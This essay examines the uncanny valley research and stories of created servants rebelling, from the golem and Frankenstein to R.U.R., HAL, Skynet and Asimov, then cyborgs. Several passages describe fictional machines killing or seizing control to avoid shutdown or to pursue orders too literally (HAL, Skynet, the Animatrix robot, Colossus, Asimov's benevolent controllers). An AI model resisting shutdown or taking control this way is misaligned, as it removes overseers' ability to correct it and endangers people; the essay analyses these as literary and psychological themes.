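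Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, assembled 182 faces, 122 of robots and 60 of people. The 358 participants, aged about 21 on average, came from six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. They did three tasks about a week apart. They rated how mechanical or human each face looked, from −100 to +100. They sorted each face by clicking a "robot" or "human" button while software recorded the path of the mouse, which tends to swerve towards the other button when someone is unsure. Finally, they rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with the figure in an everyday situation, such as asking it a question at a museum.

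The study found an uncanny valley, but not quite where Mori had drawn it. Liking rose to −18 for very mechanical faces, dropped to −67 for faces with a likeness score of about −24, and then climbed to +60 for faces almost indistinguishable from human ones. The most disliked robots therefore looked more mechanical than human, and even the first peak was below zero. Mathur and colleagues warn that Mori's advice to aim for that peak could badly hurt a robot's social success.

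People switched from "robot" to "human" at a likeness score of about +43, far from the bottom of the valley. They almost always recognised the most disliked faces as robots, and on average they did not dislike the faces that confused them most. The three main measures of confusion each accounted for between −2 and 8 per cent of the effect of likeness on liking, and none of these shares was distinguishable from zero. This is strong evidence against category conflict as the explanation, at least for still photographs of faces. Photographs cannot reproduce the situation Jentsch described, in which a figure in a dark room may or may not have moved.

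Other explanations remain possible, partly because one of the study's scales ran from "friendly and pleasant" to "unpleasant and creepy". Someone who finds a robot ugly and someone who finds it eerie could give it the same score.

Mathur and colleagues consider mismatched features a promising alternative explanation. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) offers some support. It screened 468 studies, kept 72, and found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. Studies that distorted faces produced the largest effects. A face with displaced or enlarged eyes has mismatched parts, but it may also look diseased, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

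Blends of a photograph of a car with a computer rendering of it also mix levels of realism, but Mathur and colleagues report that such pictures of objects seem to cause a weaker reaction than pictures of people. Pictures of animals do seem to cause the reaction. This is some evidence that mismatched realism alone doesn't explain the reaction, which may concern living bodies.

### Machines that seem to feel

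Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, suggested that a lifelike face unsettles people because it hints at feelings they don't expect a machine to have. They drew on earlier evidence that people judge minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People readily grant machines some agency but hardly any experience.

Their first experiment used Kaspar, a child-sized robot with a humanlike face. They recruited 120 people in subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second video of either Kaspar's face or the wiring at the back of its head. People who saw the face felt more uneasy, averaging 1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5. They were also more inclined to think that the robot could feel pain or fear, but not that it was better at planning. The belief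 that the robot could feel explained part of the difference in unease, while beliefs about its agency did not. However, both averages were near the bottom of the scale, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching.

In the second experiment, which did not involve a face, 45 people each read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One version described it as an ordinary but very powerful computer, another as able to plan ahead and act independently, and another as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The feeling computer scored 3.27 for unease, against 1.22 for the ordinary one and 1.36 for the planning one. In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man. They found him more unnerving when told he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear than when told he could not plan.

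A few words about feelings raised unease by about two points on a five-point scale, whereas Kaspar's face had raised it by less than half a point. The comparison is rough, because the participants and materials differed, and students may simply have found a questionnaire about a computer that feels hunger bizarre. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews a statistical analysis of earlier experiments. In that analysis, appearance often had a stronger effect on eeriness than a description of feelings, and the description's effect became negligible once people could also see the robot. Gray and Wegner also cite evidence that monkeys show the uncanny valley, presumably without having any beliefs about whether machines can feel. Believing that a machine has feelings does seem to cause unease, but mainly when people have little to look at.

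### The threat to being human

People may also dislike humanlike machines because they blur the distinction between humans and machines. Social psychologists have long studied how groups defend the features that set them apart, and Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) applied this idea to humanity as a group. In two studies, they showed participants pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoid robots and androids. Worry about harm to humans rose from each type to the next. In the first study, the researchers attributed this to the robots' appearance rather than to the minds participants saw in them, contrary to what Gray and Wegner would expect. In the second, participants also judged androids the greatest threat to the distinction between humans and robots, and that judgement accounted for their worry.

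The pattern does not show whether a perfect copy would be the most threatening. The androids in the pictures were imperfect, so they could lie on the downward slope of Mori's valley. Someone who mistook a flawless android for a person would feel no threat until they learned the truth. That discovery might be worse than seeing any imperfect copy, but researchers cannot test this with pictures that people already know are of robots.

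Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) varied robots' autonomy instead of their looks. Participants felt more threatened by robots presented as autonomous than by non-autonomous ones, both in practical matters such as jobs and safety and in their sense of human uniqueness. Both kinds of threat were associated with more negative attitudes to robots and more opposition to robotics research. Unlike unease at a humanlike face, this reaction is to something people can name and argue about.

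### Where the valley does not appear

Many experiments find no uncanny valley because they do not include the figures that would produce one. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) pooled 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. People liked more humanlike robots better, up to a medium level of human likeness, but so few studies had used very humanlike robots that Mara and colleagues could not say whether liking then dropped. Other experiments use only pictures from the far side of the valley, where liking rises with human likeness. Mathur and colleagues point out that some studies used as few as three pictures from a narrow, very humanlike range.

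Eeriness sometimes has little effect on how people judge a figure. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like* (2026), a study of virtual doctors driven by language models, ratings of the humanlike doctor's eeriness correlated only weakly with how competent or present it seemed, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. They were in the expected direction (−0.19 for competence), so a larger study might have found a modest negative effect. Participants also rated the doctor as not very human, which may have kept it out of the uncanny valley.

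Sensitivity also varies between people. Freud said he was unusually insensitive to the uncanny and had not felt it for a long time. Jentsch thought that nurses and others who often see disturbing sights lose the reaction. It can also weaken without long exposure. Mara and Appel found that an android seemed less eerie to people who had first read a story about it.

### Fear of a machine without a face

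Most of these explanations barely apply to Skynet. It is a computer network, so it has no skin that could look diseased, no eyes that could clash with its mouth, and no body that someone could mistake for a person in a dark room. Mori's guess that the unease serves self-preservation would also exclude it, because he had nearby dangers such as corpses in mind, and Skynet is a distant threat, more like a storm.

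Words can suggest that a machine has feelings. In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and Jang and colleagues note that the public was especially struck by its professed fear of being turned off. Their review also describes experiments in which people found empathetic virtual characters eerier when they believed a computer rather than a human controlled them, although the characters looked the same.

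Jang and colleagues then tested how much a machine should disclose about itself. In an online session, 193 Korean students discussed stress, relationships and time management with an AI counsellor, shown as either a photograph of a woman or a faceless device. The counsellor gave advice as plain fact, recounted a painful experience that it said someone else had confided in it, or described the same experience and its negative feelings as its own. With the faceless device, closeness ratings rose from 3.25 for plain advice to 4.21 for the second-hand story on a seven-point scale, then fell when the counsellor claimed the experience as its own. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as the disclosures became more personal.

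The drop resembles Mori's valley, but it was a drop in closeness and trust, and the researchers did not ask whether the counsellor was frightening. The counsellor was a script that students answered by pressing buttons, and the final analysis left out 21 people from one group after an unusual burst of responses. The study still suggests that talk of feelings can repel people even when there is no face, though a moderate amount attracts them.

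People who believe that a machine has feelings may also want to protect it, even when it could be dangerous, as in the classic uprising story. Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, asked 519 people to imagine that the maker of their home robot had told them to reset it because of a possibly dangerous fault, while the robot begged them not to erase its memories. Their willingness to reset it did not detectably differ between pictures of a fully human face, an ambiguous one and an obvious robot. People who tended to attribute minds to animals, machines and natural things were less willing, but this tendency explained only about 4 per cent of the variation.

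This explanation also fits fear of an uprising poorly, because that fear concerns a machine's ability to plan and act rather than feel. Skynet is dangerous because it plans and acts for itself, but Gray and Wegner's readers were about as calm about a computer that did this as about an ordinary one. Autonomy did raise alarm in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, which asked about threats to safety, jobs and human identity. Those threats are closer to what people mean when they say they are afraid of AI. When Jentsch's traveller recognises that the trunk is a snake, he no longer finds it uncanny, but he still has good reason to fear it.

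## Stories in which created servants rebel

Storytellers have offered many explanations for why a created servant stops serving, from cruelty to a badly worded order, and some of them do not require the servant to want anything. The golem of Jewish tales is a human figure that a rabbi shapes from earth and brings to life with holy words, and in several of these tales it never stops obeying.

### The golem and the erased letter

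In *The Golem in Berlin* (2016), the historian Peter Schäfer traces the golem to the Babylonian Talmud, in which a rabbi makes a man who cannot speak. A colleague recognises that the man was made by magic and turns him back into dust. Two other sages make only a calf, and they eat it for dinner. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish mystics in the Rhineland shaped figures from unworked soil and recited long sequences of letters and numbers over them. They believed that the right order brought a figure to life and the reverse order returned it to the earth. They only wanted to show that they had this power, and they gave the golem no work.

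Golems became dangerous in stories once storytellers made them servants. In 1674 the Christian writer Christoph Arnold recorded a story that Polish Jews told about Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, who had died in 1583. The rabbi made a golem to do his housework and wrote *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. The golem kept growing bigger and stronger. He could stop it by erasing the first letter, which would leave *met*, "dead", but by the time he decided to do so he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered the golem to take off its boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter. It turned back into clay, and its weight crushed him.

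The rabbi's trick worked only because this golem obeyed him to the end. The rabbi died because he had let the useful golem grow for too long. In the version that Elijah's descendant Jacob Emden wrote down in 1748, the rabbi fears that the golem will destroy the world, and he survives with a scarred face.

Other golems are dangerous because they take commands too literally or become unruly and violent, according to EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)*. In tales Schäfer describes, the golem begins to develop a mind, wants to go to school or falls in love, and it obeys its rabbi less as it becomes more human.

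The best-known golem is that of Judah Loew, a Prague rabbi who died in 1609 and whom Jewish writers call the Maharal. In *The Golem of Prague*, the Jewish Museum in Prague's retelling of the legend, Loew makes the figure from riverbank clay to guard the ghetto. When it grows violent one Sabbath evening, he erases the letter, and its body is put in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) reports that neither the builders who renovated the attic in 1883 nor a film crew that visited in 1984 found any trace of a golem.

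The legend of Rabbi Loew's golem is much younger than Loew. Leiman points out that no Hebrew work from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century mentions it. In a sermon of 1780, the Prague-born rabbi Yedidiah Tiah Weil listed famous golems, including one by an earlier Prague rabbi, but left out Loew's. The earliest firm evidence Leiman found dates from 1836. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) has since traced the story to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn.

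The Prague golem appeared in print later than both Frankenstein's creature and Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it from flooding the house. Schäfer says the poem descends directly from the episode in which Loew's wife puts the golem to housework. The dates make that unlikely unless people were telling the Prague story long before anyone wrote it down. Goethe also had an older model, since the Greek satirist Lucian had told much the same tale in the second century.

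Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, did much to shape the image of the golem as a defender of persecuted Jews. In 1909 he published tales of Loew's golem that he attributed to Loew's son-in-law. Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* calls the book a literary hoax, noting that one character is a cardinal who never served in Prague. Rosenberg's golem foils criminals who accuse Jews of ritual murder, and Leiman observes that it never kills anyone.

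### Frankenstein's abandoned creature

Unlike these golems, the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has many grievances against its maker. Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a man from parts of corpses. When it opens its eyes, he finds it hideous and runs away. Left alone, the creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family in their cottage. When it introduces itself to the blind old father, he is kind to it, but then his son comes home and beats it. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend", the creature tells Victor.

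The creature promises that if Victor makes him a female companion, the two of them will go to South America and never trouble anyone again. Victor agrees and starts work, then tears the second body apart. The creature has already killed Victor's young brother, and he now kills his closest friend and his bride.

Shelley leaves room to doubt the creature's account. Readers have only his word that kindness would have made him good, and they hear it through Victor, who hates him. Still, the book offers no explanation for his violence as strong as ill-treatment. Victor destroys the companion because of a different fear, that the couple would have children and "a race of devils" would threaten the human species even if the creature kept his promise.

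### Samuel Butler's machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to engines and clocks. His letter to a Christchurch newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", argued that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and that people were doing the work of selection by building better ones each year. Butler warned that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called for an immediate war to the death against machines.

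Three chapters of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) develop the idea that machines could evolve to become people's masters. A traveller reaches a country that long ago destroyed every machine invented in the preceding 271 years, and he reads the book that persuaded its people to do so. Its author compares the progress of machines over a thousand years with that of living things over millions, and concludes that it is safer to stop machines now than to wait. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce by themselves, he replies that red clover cannot either, because it needs bees to pollinate it, and that people do the same for machines. To the objection that machines serve people, he replies that the servant has already become something of a master, because people would starve if they had to give up all their machines at once.

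In *Erewhon*, Butler also includes a rival writer who argues that machines are extra limbs and that a spade is only an extension of the forearm. The Erewhonians reject his view, and it is hard to tell which side Butler favoured, since the book is a satire.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a fictional writer describes machines that never need to rebel. People tend them because each improvement is profitable, and anyone who refuses falls behind a neighbour who doesn't. The writer suspects that machines may one day become conscious, but his argument rests on human dependence and would work even if they never did. Novelists soon preferred open conflict. In *The Wreck of the World* (1889), which Reginald Colebrooke Reade published under the name William Grove, thinking machines revolt against humanity in 1948.

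### The robots of *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play combines Butler's slow replacement with an armed revolt, and its characters disagree about the cause. In the English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the engineer young Rossum designed the robot by leaving out every part of a human being that does not help with work, including happiness. A robot costs 150 dollars and does the work of two and a half men. When a visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that the typist Sulla is a robot, the manager, Harry Domin, offers to have Sulla cut open as proof, and Sulla does not object.

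Now and then a robot throws down its tools and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to be ground up. Helena thinks it may be the beginning of a soul. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, is giving robots the ability to feel pain because without it they keep damaging themselves.

Ten years later, Helena has married Domin and women everywhere have stopped having children. American workmen have attacked the robots that took their jobs, and other people have given the robots guns to fight back. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and in one occupied territory these soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on a commander's orders. Then the robots order one another to kill every human, spare the factories and go back to work.

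While the robots surround the house, the people inside argue about who is to blame. Gall blames himself because he secretly changed the robots' "irritability" three years earlier. Helena admits she asked him to give them souls so that they would understand people and stop hating them. Busman, the business manager, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million. He blames the number of robots, which the company increased to meet demand. Gall also blames the governments that taught robots to fight, and the builder Alquist blames everyone who put profit and progress first.

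Gall's change seems to explain why some robots want to revolt, since the unaltered ones want nothing, and Busman's figures seem to explain why a revolt would succeed. Kindness does not prevent the revolt, even though Helena has put Radius, one of the altered robots, in charge of the library so that he can read everything and prove that robots are the equals of people. Radius tells her, "I want to be master over people," and later leads the attack. When the last human being asks why the robots killed everyone else, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history.

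The victory is ruinous for the robots too. Helena has burned the only instructions for making them, eight million die in the first year, and the rest will be gone within twenty years. Čapek leaves some hope in two altered robots who fall in love. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a translation from the 1990s included a chilling final speech by a robot named Damon that was new to English-speaking audiences.

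### HAL, Skynet and the Matrix

With computers, writers could imagine a servant that ran a whole ship or an army without a body. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 controls a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage, but the two astronauts who are awake do not. When HAL reports a fault in a working part, the astronauts go where it cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues before the survivor, Dave Bowman, shuts it down.

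In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Kubrick never explains why the computer HAL makes its first mistake. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside the film, attributes it to a conflict between HAL's duty to be truthful and its orders to keep a secret. HAL then kills because it is threatened with disconnection. Clarke adds that HAL mistakes disconnection for death because it has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again.

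The account of Skynet's rebellion changes between the first two *Terminator* films. In the first (1984), a soldier from the future says the defence network grew intelligent and saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. He mentions no attempt to switch it off. In the second (1991), people try to switch Skynet off, and it launches missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. In the first version, Skynet could be applying its military task too broadly, while in the second it is closer to acting in self-defence.

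In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep human beings in pods for their energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary life. The rebel leader Morpheus does not know which side began the war, only that people darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of short films, shows what led to the war. A household robot kills an owner who means to scrap it, and explains in court that it did not want to die. People respond by destroying robots in large numbers. The surviving robots establish their own country and apply to join the United Nations, which rejects them. The machines imprison humanity only after human armies attack them.

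### Four causes and the minds they need

Most of these plots rest on one or more of four causes, which make very different demands on the machine.

| Cause | Stories | What the made being needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | *Frankenstein*, *The Animatrix* | Feelings, a memory of its treatment and a sense that it deserved better |
| Literal obedience | "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", "With Folded Hands ..." | Only the ability to carry out an order |
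| Self-preservation | HAL, Skynet in the second film | Fear of death, or a task that it could not finish if someone switched it off |
| Replacement | *Erewhon*, the end of human births in *R.U.R.* | Nothing, provided people come to depend on it or can no longer compete |

A servant needs a humanlike mind to rebel out of grievance, because a machine that did not mind serving would have no reason to avenge its servitude, however badly its owners behaved. A machine with a much less humanlike mind could still turn on its makers by following its orders too literally. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer whose job is to prevent war takes control of the world's missiles and threatens to use them on anyone who disobeys. It understands enough to outwit its makers, but it doesn't need to hate them.

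It is harder to tell whether self-preservation requires a humanlike mind, because writers usually show it as terror. Clarke's HAL is afraid to die, but a machine could resist disconnection without fear, simply because it had been ordered to finish a mission and could not do so while switched off. Without HAL's fear, *2001* would lose the scene in which HAL pleads with Bowman as its mind fades, but it could keep the murders. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, early theorists of computing and automatic control, drew on stories that work without a humanlike mind, Turing on Butler and Wiener on Goethe's apprentice.

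The golem of Chełm does not fit any of the four causes. It has no complaint, misreads no order and does not defend itself. It becomes too big to control, which is similar to the problem Busman describes.

### The robot as a slave

Some scholars think the servants' grievance deserves the most attention because robot stories are about slavery. Kevin LaGrandeur's 2013 book on early modern literature, subtitled *Artificial Slaves*, treats artificial servants as part of the history of masters and slaves. Gregory Hampton's *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015) connects fictional robots with the enslaved people of American history. On this reading, audiences who fear a robot uprising share the fear of slave owners and side with them.

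*R.U.R.* supports the reading in many details. The word "robot" comes from the Czech word for forced labour. When Helena says that her town council engaged some robots, Domin corrects her, because robots are "bought and sold". She belongs to a Humanity League that wants to free them, and the managers find the idea of paying them wages very funny. When a robot refuses to work, they diagnose a mechanical fault. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright similarly invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why enslaved people ran away. Domin says he wanted to make all mankind an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

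Other details suggest that the robots represent industrial workers. They call humans parasites and address their manifesto to robots throughout the world, much as communists called on the workers of the world. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands. The serfs' *robota*, which the Habsburg empire abolished in 1848, also differed from the trade in human beings that Hampton has in mind. The two readings are compatible, but a play about class gives the audience less reason to identify with the owners.

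A bigger difficulty with reading *R.U.R.* as a play about slavery is that the robots' owners are right, at first, that robots feel less than people do. American slaveholders made the same claim about the people they owned, and it was false. Čapek's unaltered robots feel almost no pain and have no interest in staying alive, so Helena's campaign to free them makes little sense until Gall gives some of them something to want. The play is about slavery to the extent that the company goes on selling robots after it has begun to give them interests that can be violated.

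*Frankenstein* is hard to read as a story about slavery. Victor never gives the creature a task, never profits from him and wants only to be rid of him. The creature complains that everyone shuns him, which is closer to a neglected child's complaint than a slave's. When he uses the word "slave", he means Victor, whom he tells, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Readers later connected the book to slavery. In 1824 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, argued in Parliament against freeing slaves at once by comparing a freed man to the creature in a recent romance, with an adult's strength and a child's reason.

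### Asimov's laws and the Frankenstein complex

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which people build a robot and it destroys them, and he called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. Engineers add safeguards to dangerous tools, so he imagined them doing the same with robots. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) lists his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

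The order of Asimov's laws guards against two of the usual causes of revolt. A robot must put its own survival last, so it cannot kill to save itself the way HAL does, and it cannot hurt its owner even if it resents him. The laws also make the robot a perfect slave, which most of Asimov's characters accept without much discussion. The public in his stories remains afraid, and manufacturers sometimes hide faults to reassure it.

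Asimov's plots depend on what the laws fail to settle. In "Runaround" (1942), the first story to state them, two men on Mercury casually send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous for Speedy, whose makers strengthened its third law because it was expensive. It retreats from the danger when it gets close and returns to follow the order when it gets farther away, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. Repeating the order does not help. One of the men finally walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the first law overrides everything else.

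In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research station has weakened the first law in a few robots because ordinary ones kept pulling scientists away from harmless doses of radiation. The altered law still forbids these robots to harm people, but no longer requires them to prevent harm. When an irritated physicist tells one of them to get lost, it takes the insult as an order and hides among 62 robots that look exactly like it. It is so determined to stay hidden that it eventually attacks the psychologist who identifies it.

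In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines take control of humanity without disobeying their instructions. Powerful computers manage the world's economy, and people who oppose them keep suffering small professional setbacks. The computers have decided that humanity would come to harm without them, so the first law requires them to stay in charge. The psychologist who works this out is pleased. Asimov's answer to the fear of revolt had led him to Butler's conclusion that machines would become humanity's masters, although Asimov's machines are more benevolent.

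Osawa and colleagues stress that Asimov's laws of robotics are a narrative device, and that most of the stories in his collection *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from the laws alone. Even so, a robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter both refer to them. The laws rank a robot's duties but do not define words such as "harm" and "human being", and those words cause much of the trouble in the stories. In a 1990 survey of science fiction terms, the Polish scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz observed that the plots of many later robot uprisings depend on a robot breaking the laws or finding a way round them.

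### How many fictional machines are hostile?

Famous examples make hostile machines seem typical, but checking this requires a count of friendly and hostile machines. Cave and Dihal catalogued hopes and fears and did not make such a count. Osawa and colleagues came closer by asking experts to rate how friendly each machine was.

The researchers worked with six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, who chose 115 artificial intelligences from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States, and 93 came from novels and seven from films. Two experts scored features such as friendliness and consciousness on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The experts' scores agreed closely. The researchers then used a statistical method to group similar characters.

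| Type | Number | Example | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The robot mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 |

The average friendliness score, weighted by the size of each type, is about 0.73, well towards the friendly end. Skynet's type is among the friendliest, so Skynet is evidently an exception among fictional networks. The types did not differ statistically significantly in friendliness, and scores varied widely within each type.

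The sample cannot show how often audiences encounter hostile machines. The experts were told to look for variety, influence and originality, and they kept only the first of any group of similar machines, so a hundred imitations of the Terminator would count as one. Nearly half the characters are Japanese, which may raise the scores because machines in Japanese fiction are friendlier. The sample includes few films, although films reach the largest audiences.

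In 2026, researchers at the University of Tsukuba studied AI characters as partners in relationships with people and found that their roles and degrees of autonomy varied. Omar Mubin and colleagues (2019) classified mentions of 21 famous fictional robots in engineering papers. Of 121 mentions, 60 were utopian, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. WALL-E, a gentle rubbish-collecting robot, appeared 20 times and the Terminator twice. These figures reflect which robots engineers choose to mention, and engineers have an obvious reason to prefer gentle ones.

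## The cyborg and the fear of becoming a machine

In an uprising story, the machine is separate from the people it attacks, who remain human. A cyborg story puts the machine inside the person, which makes the danger harder to locate. Clynes and Kline, who coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, saw the mixture as an advantage. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that carries a little water with it to live on land. The water would soon run out, they argued, so a clever fish would instead build an instrument for breathing air.

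### A rat with a pump under its skin

The astronaut's instruments were to work by feedback, as a thermostat does. In one example from *Cyborgs and Space*, a sensor measures blood pressure and a pump releases a drug to raise or lower it. The dose depends on the difference between the reading and a target chosen for the conditions of space. A similar loop would detect radiation and inject protective drugs.

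An inventor named S. Rose had already developed the pump, a capsule seven centimetres long. Versions of it could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. The article includes a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin, and the caption calls the animal "one of the first Cyborgs". The rat only partly met the article's definition of a cyborg, because its pump ran at a set rate and no sensor adjusted the dose to the state of the animal's body.

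Clynes and Kline wanted automatic control to protect the mind, including its capacity to feel. Without such control, they wrote, the traveller "becomes a slave to the machine", whereas a cyborg would be free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

Some of their plans were drastic, such as replacing the lungs with a fuel cell and using drugs or cooled blood to put the crew into something like hibernation. The press enjoyed these ideas. Afflictor's *To Keep From Getting Numbed Their Brains Will Be Warmed* quotes a *Life* magazine article that described cyborgs who would wear skintight suits in unsealed cabins, exposed to a near vacuum.

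Clynes and Kline thought that an astronaut on a long voyage might have a psychotic episode, deny it and refuse medicine. They proposed that a crewmate, or someone on Earth, should then be able to trigger the drug pump by remote control. The reasoning is medical and humane, but the precaution seems more troubling now because it would let another person alter the astronaut's mind through a device that the astronaut cannot take off.

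### The Cybermen, RoboCop and the Borg

The Cybermen first appeared in 1966 in "The Tenth Planet", a serial in the British television series *Doctor Who*. Kit Pedler, a medical researcher, invented them with the script editor Gerry Davis at a time when surgeons were learning to transplant organs. The Cybermen come from Mondas, Earth's lost twin, and were once much like human beings. Their lives were growing shorter, so their doctors made spare parts until they could replace almost the whole body. The doctors also removed emotions from the brain because they considered them weaknesses.

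Most of these steps are ordinary medicine taken further than usual. When a young woman named Polly protests that some astronauts are about to die, a Cyberman cannot see why he should care. He points out that people are dying all over her world and she does not care about them. The Cybermen offer to make humans like themselves, and they think this is generous. The loss of feeling is especially frightening because people who have undergone it can no longer regret it, so they cannot warn anyone else. However, the Cybermen became cold because they made a separate decision to operate on their emotions, not because they replaced a heart or an arm.

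In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), the company Omni Consumer Products runs the Detroit police. A gang guns down officer Alex Murphy, and the company builds what remains of him into a metal body. The doctors save one of his arms, but an executive has them remove it because he wants the whole body to be artificial. A colleague reassures him that Murphy signed release forms when he joined the force and is legally dead, so the company can do almost anything it likes with him.

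The company wipes Murphy's memory and programs him to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A secret fourth directive prevents him from acting against its senior executives. When he tries to arrest one of them, his body seizes up, and the man explains that the company cannot have its products turning against it. The directive is a sensible safeguard for the company, much like the ones Asimov gave his robots, but it means that Murphy, who is beginning to remember his wife and son, does not fully control his own body. He never overcomes the directive, and can shoot the executive only after the head of the company fires the man, which removes him from its protection. At the end Murphy gives his own name when asked, although the company still owns his body.

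The Borg first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989 as a species that fits its infants with machinery and joins its members' minds into one. They became more frightening the next year, when they began doing the same to adults of other species. They capture the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, fill him with implants and use what he knows to destroy a fleet. His crew rescues him, and in a later episode he weeps as he tells his brother that he tried to stop them and was not strong enough. In a 1992 episode, a young Borg cut off from the rest acquires the name Hugh and learns to say "I".

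Each of these stories is about a different loss, although Cave and Dihal classify them all under inhumanity, a fear that relatively few people in Britain recognise. The Cybermen lose emotion but can still argue and plan. Murphy recovers his emotions but loses ownership of his body. Picard feels horror throughout, but none of his actions are his alone. Someone in Murphy's position would need legal rights over the device and its software, while someone in Picard's would need a way to disconnect. Neither would help a Cyberman, who would see no reason to disconnect.

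Some stories of the period portrayed cyborgs favourably. Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg* (1972) became the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, in which a test pilot with bionic limbs and a bionic eye remains a likeable hero. He works for the government agency that paid for them, and the series mostly presents this arrangement as good luck.

### Haraway, Clark and the mixed human being

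The American scholar Donna Haraway, a biologist by training, thought it was a mistake to be horrified by the mixing of human and machine. In the essay now known as "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), she argued that science and technology had already worn away the boundaries between human and animal, between organism and machine, and between the physical and the non-physical. In her view, people were already hybrids, and the search for a pure human nature was futile.

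Haraway was arguing mainly against feminists who appealed to an experience or a nature that all women shared. She replied that such appeals had often left out women of colour, and proposed alliances between people who choose one another, whether or not they are alike. The cyborg suited her purpose because it is obviously impure. She called it the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and added that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, she wrote, the cyborg does not expect its maker to put things right by giving it a mate.

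Haraway's argument partly answers the fear of the Borg. Their horror depends on the idea that each person begins as a sealed individual whom the collective then breaks open, and Haraway denied that anyone begins that way. Her argument helps less with Murphy, because a company decided how to combine man and machine in him, and the fourth directive prevents him from being unfaithful to his origins. Haraway acknowledged this danger, writing that a cyborg world might also mean the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet. The disability scholar Tobin Siebers raised a different objection in *Disability Theory* (2008), writing that prostheses in Haraway's essay are always a source of new powers and never of problems, whereas people who wear them put up with a good deal of discomfort.

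The British philosopher Andy Clark defended the mixture of human and machine on more everyday grounds in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). He argued that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of how they work, and that people have been doing this since long before electronics, with writing for instance. Similarly, someone wearing a watch who is asked whether they know the time will say yes before looking at it.

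The book built on a thought experiment that Clark had published with David Chalmers in 1998. Inga wants to go to a museum and remembers its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Most people would agree that Inga believed the address was correct even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the same is true of Otto, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for her, and that part of his mind is therefore outside his head. If they are right, people who join with machines do not lose a purely biological humanity, because human minds have never been purely biological.

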